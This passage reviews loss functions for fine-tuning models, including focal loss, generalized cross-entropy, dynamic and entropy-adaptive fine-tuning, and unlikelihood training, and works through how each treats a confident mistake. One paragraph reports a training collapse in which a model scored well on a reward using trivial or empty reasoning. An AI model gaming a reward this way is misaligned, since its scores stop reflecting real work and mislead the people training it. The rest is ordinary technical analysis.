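AdaFocal raises gamma by about 10% when a group's average confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.8, and lowers gamma when the group is underconfident. When gamma falls below 0.2, AdaFocal switches to inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ log p, which gives extra weight to examples the model already gets right. With a gamma of 2, the gradient weight at p = 0.9 is about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for cross-entropy, while at p = 0.1 it is 0.63 instead of 0.90. Inverse focal loss therefore makes a model more confident but weakens the updates on its mistakes.

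On ImageNet, AdaFocal switched to inverse focal loss for nearly every group and reached a calibration error of 1.9%. Before temperature scaling, it had the lowest calibration error in 14 of 15 combinations of network and dataset. Ghosh and colleagues capped gamma at 20 for focal loss, but at 2 for inverse focal loss because training became unstable above that. Large updates may be the cause. Close to p = 1, inverse focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by about 2^γ, which is 4 at a gamma of 2 and 32 at a gamma of 5.

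Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) propose a dual focal loss, which replaces 1 − p in the factor with 1 − p + r, where r is the highest probability among the answers ranked below the correct one. With gamma 2 and a probability of 0.5 on the correct answer, the factor is 0.98 if the next answer has 0.49, but 0.26 if it has 0.01. The loss therefore gives more weight to examples where the two probabilities are close, and it improved calibration on several image datasets. It does little for a confident mistake, because r leaves out every answer ranked above the correct one. If a model gives Sydney 0.99 and the correct answer, Canberra, 0.005, r is at most 0.005, because Sydney's 0.99 is excluded.

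### A language model trained on its own answers

Developers have a similar reason to give easy examples less weight when fine-tuning language models. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that, in models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning on facts a model has already learned makes it overconfident, and ordinary fine-tuning data contain many such facts.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested focal loss on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers, right or wrong. They checked its confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions. At the start, the model answered 57% of these correctly with an average confidence of 96%, so it was making many confident mistakes. To measure any change, the researchers first calibrated the model by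 dividing its logits by a temperature of about 10.5, which they kept for the later rounds.

| After five rounds (averages of three runs) | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, at the original temperature | +4.9 points | −13.2 points |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 70.4% | 74.2% |

Focal loss improved the model's ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which had started at 71.1%, but it made the model underconfident by more than cross-entropy had made it overconfident. In a single run with gamma 3, the underconfidence grew to 20 points. Sumit and colleagues repaired most of the damage to calibration without using any correct answers. In each round, they chose a new temperature that restored the average spread of the model's predictions to its starting level. This reduced the calibration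 error from 0.147 to 0.094, close to cross-entropy's 0.090, and kept the better ranking.

It is less clear that focal loss is responsible for the ranking. Training with cross-entropy on half the answers gave 72.1%, and with three runs each, the researchers could not rule out that focal loss helps simply by training the model less. The model also becomes underconfident only after its logits are divided by 10.5. Without that division, its calibration error fell only from 0.391 to about 0.357, so it was still far too confident. Focal loss also could not have corrected many wrong answers in this experiment, because the training data contained only the model's own answers.

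### Losses that fade on disagreement

When the labels are unreliable, a trainer may prefer the opposite policy and reduce the gradient from examples on which model and label disagree. The simplest such loss is the mean absolute error, which for a classifier with a softmax output is proportional to 1 − p. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, propose a compromise between it and cross-entropy:

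L(p) = (1 − p^q) / q

Li and colleagues later used this same family of losses for language models, writing alpha instead of q. The loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals 1 − p at q = 1. Zhang and Sabuncu mostly use q = 0.7. The table shows four losses applied to the Canberra example and to the batch with one hard example among a thousand easy ones.

| Loss | Gradient weight on Canberra at 0.005 | Hard example's share of the batch |
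|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, gamma 2 | 1.04 | 28% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.995 | 0.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.024 | 0.2% |
| Mean absolute error (as 1 − p) | 0.005 | 0.1% |

The mean absolute error has a theoretical guarantee against random labelling errors, because its values for all the possible labels of an image always add up to the same constant. Suppose a fraction η of labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other c − 1 classes. The expected loss is then

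(1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × (loss on the true label) + a constant

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the multiplier on the loss is 0.56. The wrong labels flatten the loss without moving its minimum, so a model that reaches the minimum still learns the true labels. This holds as long as the multiplier is positive, which for ten classes means fewer than 90% wrong labels.

In practice, that minimum is hard to reach. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels for 2,000 epochs using the mean absolute error, and its best accuracy was 38.3%. With cross-entropy, accuracy passed that level after seven epochs. At the start of training, nearly every correct label has a low probability, so a loss with little gradient at low probabilities provides almost no training signal.

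Generalized cross-entropy keeps enough of the gradient for the model to learn. Its truncated version has no gradient when the model gives the label a probability below 0.5. In the following results, the training labels contained artificial errors but the test labels did not.

| Test accuracy | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random errors | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
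| CIFAR-100, 40% random errors | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random errors | 18.1% | 3.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% errors between set pairs of classes | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% |

When the label errors were random, a network trained with cross-entropy first learned real patterns and then began to memorize the wrong labels. Generalized cross-entropy delayed or prevented this, but it did worse than cross-entropy in the last row, where the errors mostly swapped similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may have become confident in the wrong labels. A loss that detects errors by how much the network's predictions disagree with the labels would then miss them. On clean data, a higher q slowed learning and lowered accuracy.

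In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of generalized cross-entropy on complex datasets to underfitting, and propose a version that is easier to optimize. They report faster convergence and better calibration, especially with noisy labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way to achieve robustness, the multi-class unhinged loss, which keeps large gradients on examples the model already classifies correctly rather than shrinking gradients on apparent errors. The paper proposes a loss that combines the two strategies.

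All these methods work best when a network learns the true pattern before it fits the wrong labels, since a later disagreement then probably means that the label is wrong. But a trained model with a confident mistake disagrees with a correct label from the first step. Because early predictions are weak, Zhang and Sabuncu train on all the data for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, and 80 on CIFAR-100, before they truncate the loss. If a trainer applied the truncated loss from the first step to the model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.005, that example would have no gradient, and the model would keep answering Sydney unless updates from other examples changed that.

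## Should fine-tuning push hardest on the tokens a model finds unlikely?

Cross-entropy weights each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so fine-tuning with it pushes hardest on the tokens in the training text that the model finds least likely. This helps when the model is wrong and the text is right, but does harm when the text contains an error, as with mislabelled images in classification. In language, the model and the text can also both be right but word the answer differently.

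Suppose a worked solution in the training data continues "Therefore x = 4", where the model would have generated "So x = 4". If the model gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.02, cross-entropy pushes it up with a weight of 0.98, almost as hard as it pushes up "Canberra" as the capital of Australia when the model favors "Sydney". The update teaches the model no mathematics, but it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks.

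### Dynamic fine-tuning

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability p, held constant when computing the gradient. The gradient weight becomes p (1 − p), the same as for the loss 1 − p, so "Therefore" gets a weight of about 0.02 instead of 0.98.

Wu and colleagues base their argument on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. Fine-tuning fits this description if the model gets a reward only when its response matches the training text exactly. A response with a probability of 0.005 would match about once in 200 attempts, so the reward would have to be 200 to reproduce the cross-entropy gradient. At a probability of 0.5, it would have to be 2. The implied reward is therefore 1/p, where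 p is the probability of the response, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and poor generalization. Multiplying the loss by p sets the reward to 1 for every match.

This argument is weaker than it looks because the large rewards and the rare matches cancel out. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't sample responses, and its gradient on the target's logit never exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison as a theoretical lens, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

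Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, it averaged 18.01% with cross-entropy and 31.58% with dynamic fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 21.25%, 23.62% and 37.15%. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, cross-entropy lowered the larger model's accuracy from 6.68% to 2.48%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 8.56%.

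Wu and colleagues also tried applying one weight to a whole response. Using the response's full probability gave an average of 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. The full probability of a long response is tiny, so it leaves almost no loss to train on. The geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids such tiny weights, but it reached only 17.21%. One very unlikely token hardly lowers the mean of a long response, so that token keeps most of its gradient. The gain from dynamic fine-tuning therefore seems to come from reducing the weight of individual unlikely tokens.

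The trained model's predictions support the idea that many of these tokens reflect a choice of wording. Dynamic fine-tuning made some training tokens much more likely than before and others less likely. The least likely tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

Dynamic fine-tuning did worse on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries with answers from Wikipedia, cross-entropy raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, but dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method reinforces the model's existing predictions, which doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

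### Strong, intermediate and weak prior knowledge

Li and colleagues tested when each loss works better, using 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. They estimated a model's prior knowledge of a task from the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was 0.76 to 0.81 for mathematics, 0.50 to 0.59 for medical reasoning, and only 0.01 to 0.07 for figfont puzzles, in which the model has to read large letters made of keyboard characters. The table gives average accuracy in percent, or exact matches for the puzzles.

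| Task and model | Before training | Cross-entropy | 1 − p | Cross-entropy without tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 | – |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 | – |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 | – |
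| Puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 | – |

In mathematics, ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as 1 − p, so the exact weight on the remaining tokens matters little. Li and colleagues traced most of the damage from cross-entropy to the least likely 10% of tokens. In the same experiment, every loss they tried worked best when they trained on only the most likely 10%.

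On the puzzles, a measure of how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers resembled the right ones fell from 44.92 to 10.15 after training with 1 − p, but rose to 82.48 with cross-entropy.

Other domains followed the same pattern. In coding, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was already strong, it reached 77.8% with 1 − p and 74.7% with cross-entropy. In seven languages with little training data, including Swahili and Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B reached 11.5% with 1 − p and 16.1% with cross-entropy. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on synthetic data. Dynamic fine-tuning beat cross-entropy when the data were too difficult for the number of examples, but it had limited capacity to fit highly complex data.

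Li and colleagues also compared the losses on general instructions. The model trained with 1 − p won 41.0% of automated comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They attribute the rise to the larger models' stronger prior knowledge, but they also used lower learning rates for those models, which may have contributed.

Some of the gain in mathematics may come from sharper predictions rather than better reasoning. Both Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested mathematics by sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At that setting, a model that gives less probability to unlikely tokens makes fewer random errors. Li and colleagues tested medicine and the puzzles at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most likely token, so sharpening alone makes no difference.

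### Why the ranking reverses

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing how quickly two losses raise the true token's probability at the start of training on data with some wrong labels. The table applies their argument to a model with only two possible answers. It shows approximately how much one training example changes the right answer's probability at a learning rate of 1.

| Right answer's probability | Label in the data | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
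|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| 0.9 | wrong | −0.162 | −0.016 |
| 0.01 | right | +0.0196 | +0.0002 |
| 0.01 | wrong | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |

When the model already assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, a correct label can improve it only slightly. Under cross-entropy, one wrong label cancels the effect of nine correct ones, whereas under the loss 1 − p it cancels the effect of only one. In this example, 1 − p improves the model faster if more than about 1.2% of the labels are wrong. If more than 10% are wrong, cross-entropy makes the model worse.

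In the proof, a model counts as strong if it assigns the true token and the label a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. A weak model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Wrong labels do little harm to a weak model because it has no knowledge to lose, and it learns faster from correct labels when trained with cross-entropy. The proof also uses a simplified network in which training on one example doesn't affect the others, so it leaves out most of what happens when a model forgets.

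The result for strong models holds only if enough labels are wrong. When all labels are correct, the same proof shows that cross-entropy is better for both strong and weak models. A model's prior knowledge is therefore not enough to justify choosing 1 − p over cross-entropy, and the trainer also needs reason to believe that enough of the labels are wrong.

Li and colleagues' experiment with OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, supports this reading. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81.0% of questions correctly before training. Training on the original labels raised its accuracy to 91.0% with cross-entropy and 86.2% with 1 − p. When the researchers added small amounts of label noise, accuracy still reached 85.0% with 1 − p but fell to 27.2% with cross-entropy, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This drop is surprising because cross-entropy handled random label errors far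 better in Zhang and Sabuncu's image experiments, so the kind of error probably matters as well as the number.

### What this means for a confident mistake

A confidently wrong model has strong expectations, unlike the weak model in the proof, but they are wrong, so it fits neither of the proof's descriptions. In the table rows above for a probability of 0.01, which cover this case, a correct label helps about 100 times as much under cross-entropy as under 1 − p.

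*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) describes the weight p^α (1 − p) as an error, 1 − p, multiplied by a gate, p^α. The gate is close to zero when the model gives the target token a low probability p. This includes cases where the model is confidently wrong, so the gate also suppresses the gradient that would correct those mistakes.

Li and colleagues choose a loss using the model's average probability, which may hide a fact the model hasn't learned. Suppose the training text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model gives each of the first five tokens a probability of 0.95 and Canberra 0.005. The average is 0.79, within the range they measured for mathematics, which suggests using 1 − p as the loss. Canberra would then account for 2% of the sentence's gradient weight, compared with 80% under cross-entropy. If the trainer ignored all tokens below 0.2, Canberra would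 have no weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that predicted probability can be a poor guide to capability when a model hallucinates confidently.

### Telling uncertainty from disagreement

The target token may have a low probability because the model is uncertain and spreads probability over many tokens, or because it gives almost all the probability to another token. Entropy, which is minus the sum of p log p over all tokens, is high in the first case and near zero in the second.

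In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call tokens with both low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts", such as when a model is trained to write "truncated icosahedron" where it confidently expects "ball". They argue that these tokens cause most of the forgetting in fine-tuning. When they ignored tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, the loss of general ability nearly disappeared.

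Their method multiplies cross-entropy by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, scaled between 0 and 1. They tested it on 19,000 mathematics problems, using only correct solutions from a much larger model. The general score in the table averages results on tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese language understanding.

| Model and score | Before training | Cross-entropy | Dynamic | Entropy-adaptive |
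|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4 9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4 9B, general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning kept most of the gains in mathematics and reduced forgetting in all three models. Dynamic fine-tuning did worse than cross-entropy at mathematics every time, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. This may be because the training solutions had been checked, and dynamic fine-tuning's loss, 1 − p, helps less when the labels are reliable. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, unlike those Wu and colleagues used.

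Some of the conflicting tokens were useful. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics score of Qwen3 4B fell to 65.6. They warn against using their method to correct outdated facts, and say it can preserve a model's confident errors.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, make a different change to dynamic fine-tuning, which they say neglects the unlikely tokens that carry new behaviour. Ideally, they argue, the weight would depend on the gap between the expert's log-odds for a token and the model's, where log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). The expert's probabilities are usually unknown, so they use a single typical value, 0.93. This gives the multiplier

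p × (log-odds of 0.93 − log-odds of p)

with negative values set to zero. They report better results than cross-entropy and dynamic fine-tuning on mathematics and code. The next table compares the gradient weights on a confident mistake and on an uncertain prediction, in which 20 tokens are equally likely and one is the target.

| Method | Canberra at 0.005, Sydney at 0.99 | Target at 0.05 among 20 equal tokens | Largest possible weight |
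|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.995 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 0.02 | 0.95 | about 1 |
| InfoSFT | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

A model learns almost as much from the uncertain prediction under entropy-adaptive fine-tuning as under cross-entropy, and it learns more from it under InfoSFT than under dynamic fine-tuning. All three alternatives to cross-entropy give the confident mistake about 5% or less of their maximum weight.

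Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that methods of this kind can shrink or enlarge a token's update but can't reverse it. They fine-tune with cross-entropy, freeze the result, and then train small gates that strengthen, weaken or reverse parts of the learned change to make the model's predictions more certain. This improved on dynamic fine-tuning in mathematics, but their analysis assumes the model already favours the right answer. If Sydney still has most of the probability after cross-entropy training, making the model more certain strengthens the mistake.

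### Drift and anchoring

Dynamic fine-tuning can also be unstable. As a token's probability rises towards 0.5, its weight grows, whereas under cross-entropy it would fall. Tokens that start out more likely therefore tend to increase their lead in probability over the others. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe this as a feedback loop that concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data. In their medical experiments, the model moved far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

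The anchored version of dynamic fine-tuning adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, with a coefficient of 0.05. Llama 2 7B started with an average accuracy of 31.38%. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it scored 33.37% with cross-entropy, 29.19% with dynamic fine-tuning, and 42.03% with the anchored version. With 100,000 questions, dynamic fine-tuning overtook cross-entropy, scoring 38.06% to 35.71%, and the anchored version scored 39.98%. Drift from the base model may explain why the anchor helped dynamic fine-tuning. It doesn't explain why the combination beat cross-entropy by almost nine points on the smaller dataset, especially since adding an anchor to cross-entropy lowered its score to 30.95%.

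The anchor does little to help or hinder dynamic fine-tuning in correcting a confident mistake. With a coefficient of 0.05, its pull on Canberra's logit would balance the push from dynamic fine-tuning when Canberra's probability reached about 0.95, so it would allow most of the correction. But at a probability of 0.005, that push is only 0.005, and the anchor has no effect until the model has moved.

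A similar weighting can cause collapse in reinforcement learning. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to write reasoning that makes a known answer more probable. If the reward is the average probability of the answer's tokens, easy tokens can dominate it, and a model can score well with trivial or empty reasoning. The researchers link this to the collapse they saw in training and found that giving more weight to difficult tokens made training more robust.

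The company Writer used anchored fine-tuning for Palmyra x6, a commercial model with 744 billion parameters. Du, Kamble and colleagues (*Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, 2026) used a stronger anchor, with a coefficient of 0.1, and a learning rate of 0.0000005 to keep the model close to its base. Their benchmarks compare it with Writer's previous model and other companies' models, which differ from it in far more than the loss. The model wrote its own training examples, guided by outlines of successful solutions, and automated checks removed the failures. Such data should contain few tokens that the model finds very unlikely, so reducing their influence should discard little of the training signal.

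## Does unlikelihood training explode on confident mistakes?

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token. Its gradient on the logits never exceeds p on any token, so it does not explode on confident mistakes. Several papers incorrectly warn that this gradient grows without limit as p approaches 1 and could wreck the model. The loss value does grow without limit and can cause numerical errors, but the greater danger is that unlikelihood training pushes just as hard on words that are nearly certain because grammar requires them as on confident mistakes.

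### A cure for repetition

Language models of 2019 often got stuck in loops. A model that always generated the most likely next word might continue a list of languages with "Spanish, Italian, Spanish, Italian" and then repeat "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. Welleck and colleagues trained a model with cross-entropy on Wikipedia articles and used it to continue passages from other articles. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

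They tried unlikelihood training in two forms. The token-level form penalizes, at each position in the training text, every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the true next word. There may be hundreds of these words, but each one's gradient is weighted by its probability p, so only those the model was likely to repeat are pushed down much. In the sequence-level form, the model writes 100 words itself, and the penalty applies to words in repeated phrases. This stage took only 1,500 updates, about half of them on the model's original training loss.

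| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Cross-entropy, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 26.7 |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, hardly changed here. Crowdworkers preferred the combined method to cross-entropy in 82% of comparisons. The sequence-level form also reduced duplicates in GPT-2 from 50.6% to 4.2%, though perplexity was 18.5, compared with 15.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

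### Warnings of an explosion

Tuan and Wang derive the gradient by which unlikelihood training on a bad token raises a good token's logit. It contains the factor 1/(1 − p), where p is the bad token's probability, and they conclude that it explodes. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a wrong token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on every other logit includes a factor of 0.99/0.01, or 99. They warn of catastrophic forgetting or divergence and multiply the unlikelihood loss by 0.0001 to prevent both. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) expect gradient explosions on trivial tokens that the model predicts confidently, such as punctuation.

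All three papers also give formulas for the gradient on the unwanted token's own logit. In each, the unlikelihood part is p multiplied by either a fixed coefficient or a factor no larger than 1. That keeps it bounded, so any explosion must be in the gradient on the other logits.

For another token j with probability p(j), that gradient has the size

p(j) × p / (1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is 99 at p = 0.99 and 9,999 at p = 0.9999. But the other tokens have a total probability of only 1 − p, so p(j) shrinks as the fraction grows. Even if token j has all the remaining probability, the gradient is (1 − p) × p/(1 − p), which is p.

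In the Sydney example, where Canberra has a probability of 0.005, unlikelihood lowers Sydney's logit by 0.99, raises Canberra's by 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 and raises the others by 0.495 in total. If Sydney had a probability of 0.9999 and Canberra had half of the remainder, the factor of 99 would grow to 9,999, but Canberra's logit would still rise by only 0.5. Cross-entropy on Canberra moves these logits by about the same total amount, so an unlikelihood step on a confident mistake is no larger than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

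Tuan and Wang saw no exploding gradients when they trained on a set of dialogues. They attribute this to the low probabilities in that dataset, but the bound holds at any probability.

The factor of 99 affects which tokens gain. Unlikelihood raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so it favours the runner-up. If Melbourne has a probability of 0.004 and Canberra 0.001, Melbourne's logit rises by 0.396 and Canberra's by 0.099. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes token-level unlikelihood for raising irrelevant tokens in this way. The cross-entropy part of the loss pushes irrelevant tokens down, but according to the derivation by Welleck and colleagues, with a coefficient of 1 they still rise whenever the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5. However, cross-entropy also raises the correct token.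 If Canberra is the target, the two parts of the loss together raise its logit by 1.1 and Melbourne's by 0.39.

### Where the numbers do blow up

The unlikelihood loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 16 at p = 0.9999999, so a few very confident tokens can produce a spike in the training log. A spike doesn't by itself mean a large update, because the update depends on the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to p, 1/(1 − p), also has no upper limit, but the softmax derivative cancels it in the gradient with respect to the logits.

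This cancellation can fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 1 − p rounds to exactly zero when p exceeds about 0.9999999. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the threshold is only about 0.998. A direct implementation of unlikelihood then takes the logarithm of zero and divides by zero, and the invalid results can spread to every parameter. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related rounding error that affected about 30–40% of tokens, often chat formatting or programming syntax. The paper corrects it by recalculating the gradients of the most likely tokens in 64-bit arithmetic.

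A programmer can also prevent the division by zero by clamping 1 − p, which means replacing any value below a chosen minimum with that minimum. But in the clamped range the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. With a minimum of 0.00001, a wrong token with a probability of 0.999999 would get no correction at all. It is safer to calculate the logarithm directly from the logits:

log(1 − p) = log S − log(e^z + S)

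Here z is the unwanted token's logit and S is the sum of e^z(j) over all the other tokens. Standard library functions can compute both logarithms without forming 1 − p, and this gives the correct gradient on z, which is p.

### Words that ought to be certain

A bounded gradient can still damage a model if it acts on the wrong tokens. Suppose a trainer penalizes the whole sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the first five tokens and 0.99 to "Sydney". The gradient weights add up to 5.74, and "Sydney" accounts for only 17% of that. The rest makes the model less likely to write "The capital of Australia is".

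Cross-entropy on a correct sentence can offset some of this damage. It raises each shared token with a weight of 1 − p, while unlikelihood with a coefficient β lowers it with a weight of βp. If the token appears equally often in good and bad sentences with the same preceding words, the two balance at

p = 1 / (1 + β)

With β = 1, "capital" would settle at a probability of 0.5. If the other four shared words did the same, the model would write all five correctly only once in 32 attempts. With β = 0.01, each word would settle at 0.99. This difference in accuracy is a better reason for a small coefficient than the supposed explosion, especially in long texts. Even at 0.99 per word, a passage with 1,000 such words would contain about ten errors if the model sampled from its full distribution.

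Mu and colleagues train on long mathematical solutions, combining cross-entropy on correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability with an unlikelihood penalty on every token of wrong solutions to which it assigns high probability. Nearly all the benefit comes from the cross-entropy term. Used alone, it gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B an average accuracy of 26.2% across six benchmarks, compared with 20.2% for fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy to 25.6% for this model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. After further training with reinforcement learning, the smaller model did slightly better with the penalty (29.0% versus 28.4% without it), and the larger one scored 41.3% either way.

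A coefficient of 0.0001 reduces the push on a token with probability 0.99 to about 0.0001, so a small effect is unsurprising. The smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems was 35.4% with that coefficient, but only 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005. The middle value did worst, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap. Penalizing thousands of sound tokens in each wrong solution, or rounding errors on the highest-probability tokens, could also have contributed.

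### ExMATE

Tuan and Wang favour a different penalty, ExMATE, from earlier work on dialogue. It adds the geometric mean of the unwanted response's token probabilities, times a coefficient, to the cross-entropy on the good response. For a response of T tokens with geometric mean g, the penalty's gradient weight on a token with probability p is

g × (1 − p) / T

Within one response, ExMATE therefore puts the most weight on the least likely tokens, as gradient ascent does. In the Sydney sentence, each of the first five words gets a weight of 0.008, and Sydney gets 0.0016. Unlikelihood, also averaged over the six tokens, gives Sydney a weight of 0.165, about a hundred times as much.

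Tuan and Wang measured perplexity on the good responses and "agility", the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one. One dataset, CausalDialogue, pairs the same reply with two slightly different conversations, only one of which it fits. Unlikelihood training improved agility but raised perplexity above that of ordinary fine-tuning, while ExMATE improved both. These pairs gave direct preference optimization (DPO) almost no useful gradient, and agility stayed at zero.

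The other dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains replies that people preferred or rejected. On this dataset, DPO had the highest agility but much worse perplexity, while ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and a small gain in agility. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained with ExMATE and then DPO won 56% of comparisons against models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO, and lost 38%. ExMATE seems to work as a mild addition to fine-tuning, but its small weight on confident tokens makes it a poor choice for correcting Sydney.

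### A gate and a bounded penalty

Pei and colleagues try to find the wrong tokens automatically. Their method, Negative Self-Distillation, has a model solve a mathematics problem and then write a prompt that would make it careless, such as an instruction to play a student who skips a check. Two frozen copies of the model then assign probabilities to each token of the original solution. One copy, the negative teacher, gets the careless prompt, and the other, the reference, gets only the problem. The difference sets a gate:

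G = max(0, p(negative) − p(reference))

If the careless prompt raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the gate is 0.3. If it leaves the probability unchanged or lowers it, the gate is zero and the token gets no penalty.

The gate multiplies a penalty that Pei and colleagues designed to prevent the supposed explosion. They put the unlikelihood loss through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps it below 1:

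1 / (1 + e^(log(1 − p))) = 1 / (2 − p)

The slope of this penalty with respect to p is 1/(2 − p)². Multiplying by the softmax derivative gives the gradient weight

W(p) = p (1 − p) / (2 − p)²

This weight peaks at 0.125 when p = 2/3, slightly above the p = 0.6 that Pei and colleagues read from their graph. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0097, about a hundredth of unlikelihood's weight. Because the bounded penalty depends only on p, it hardly affects punctuation predicted this confidently, but it also hardly affects mistakes made with the same confidence.

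The gate further weakens the correction. When the reference gives a token a probability of 0.99, the careless prompt can raise that probability by at most 0.01. The table shows the weights at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, with the gate at its largest possible value.

| Penalty | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
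| Unlikelihood with largest gate | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Bounded penalty | 0.0097 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| Bounded penalty with largest gate | 0.0001 | 0.0074 | 0.056 | 0.022 |

The method also has an anchor to the reference model that slightly raises the probability of every sampled token. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Pei and colleagues use, the anchor's push at p = 0.99 is also about 0.0001, so a mistake at that level would get almost no net correction, even if the careless prompt made the model completely certain of it.

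### What Negative Self-Distillation improved

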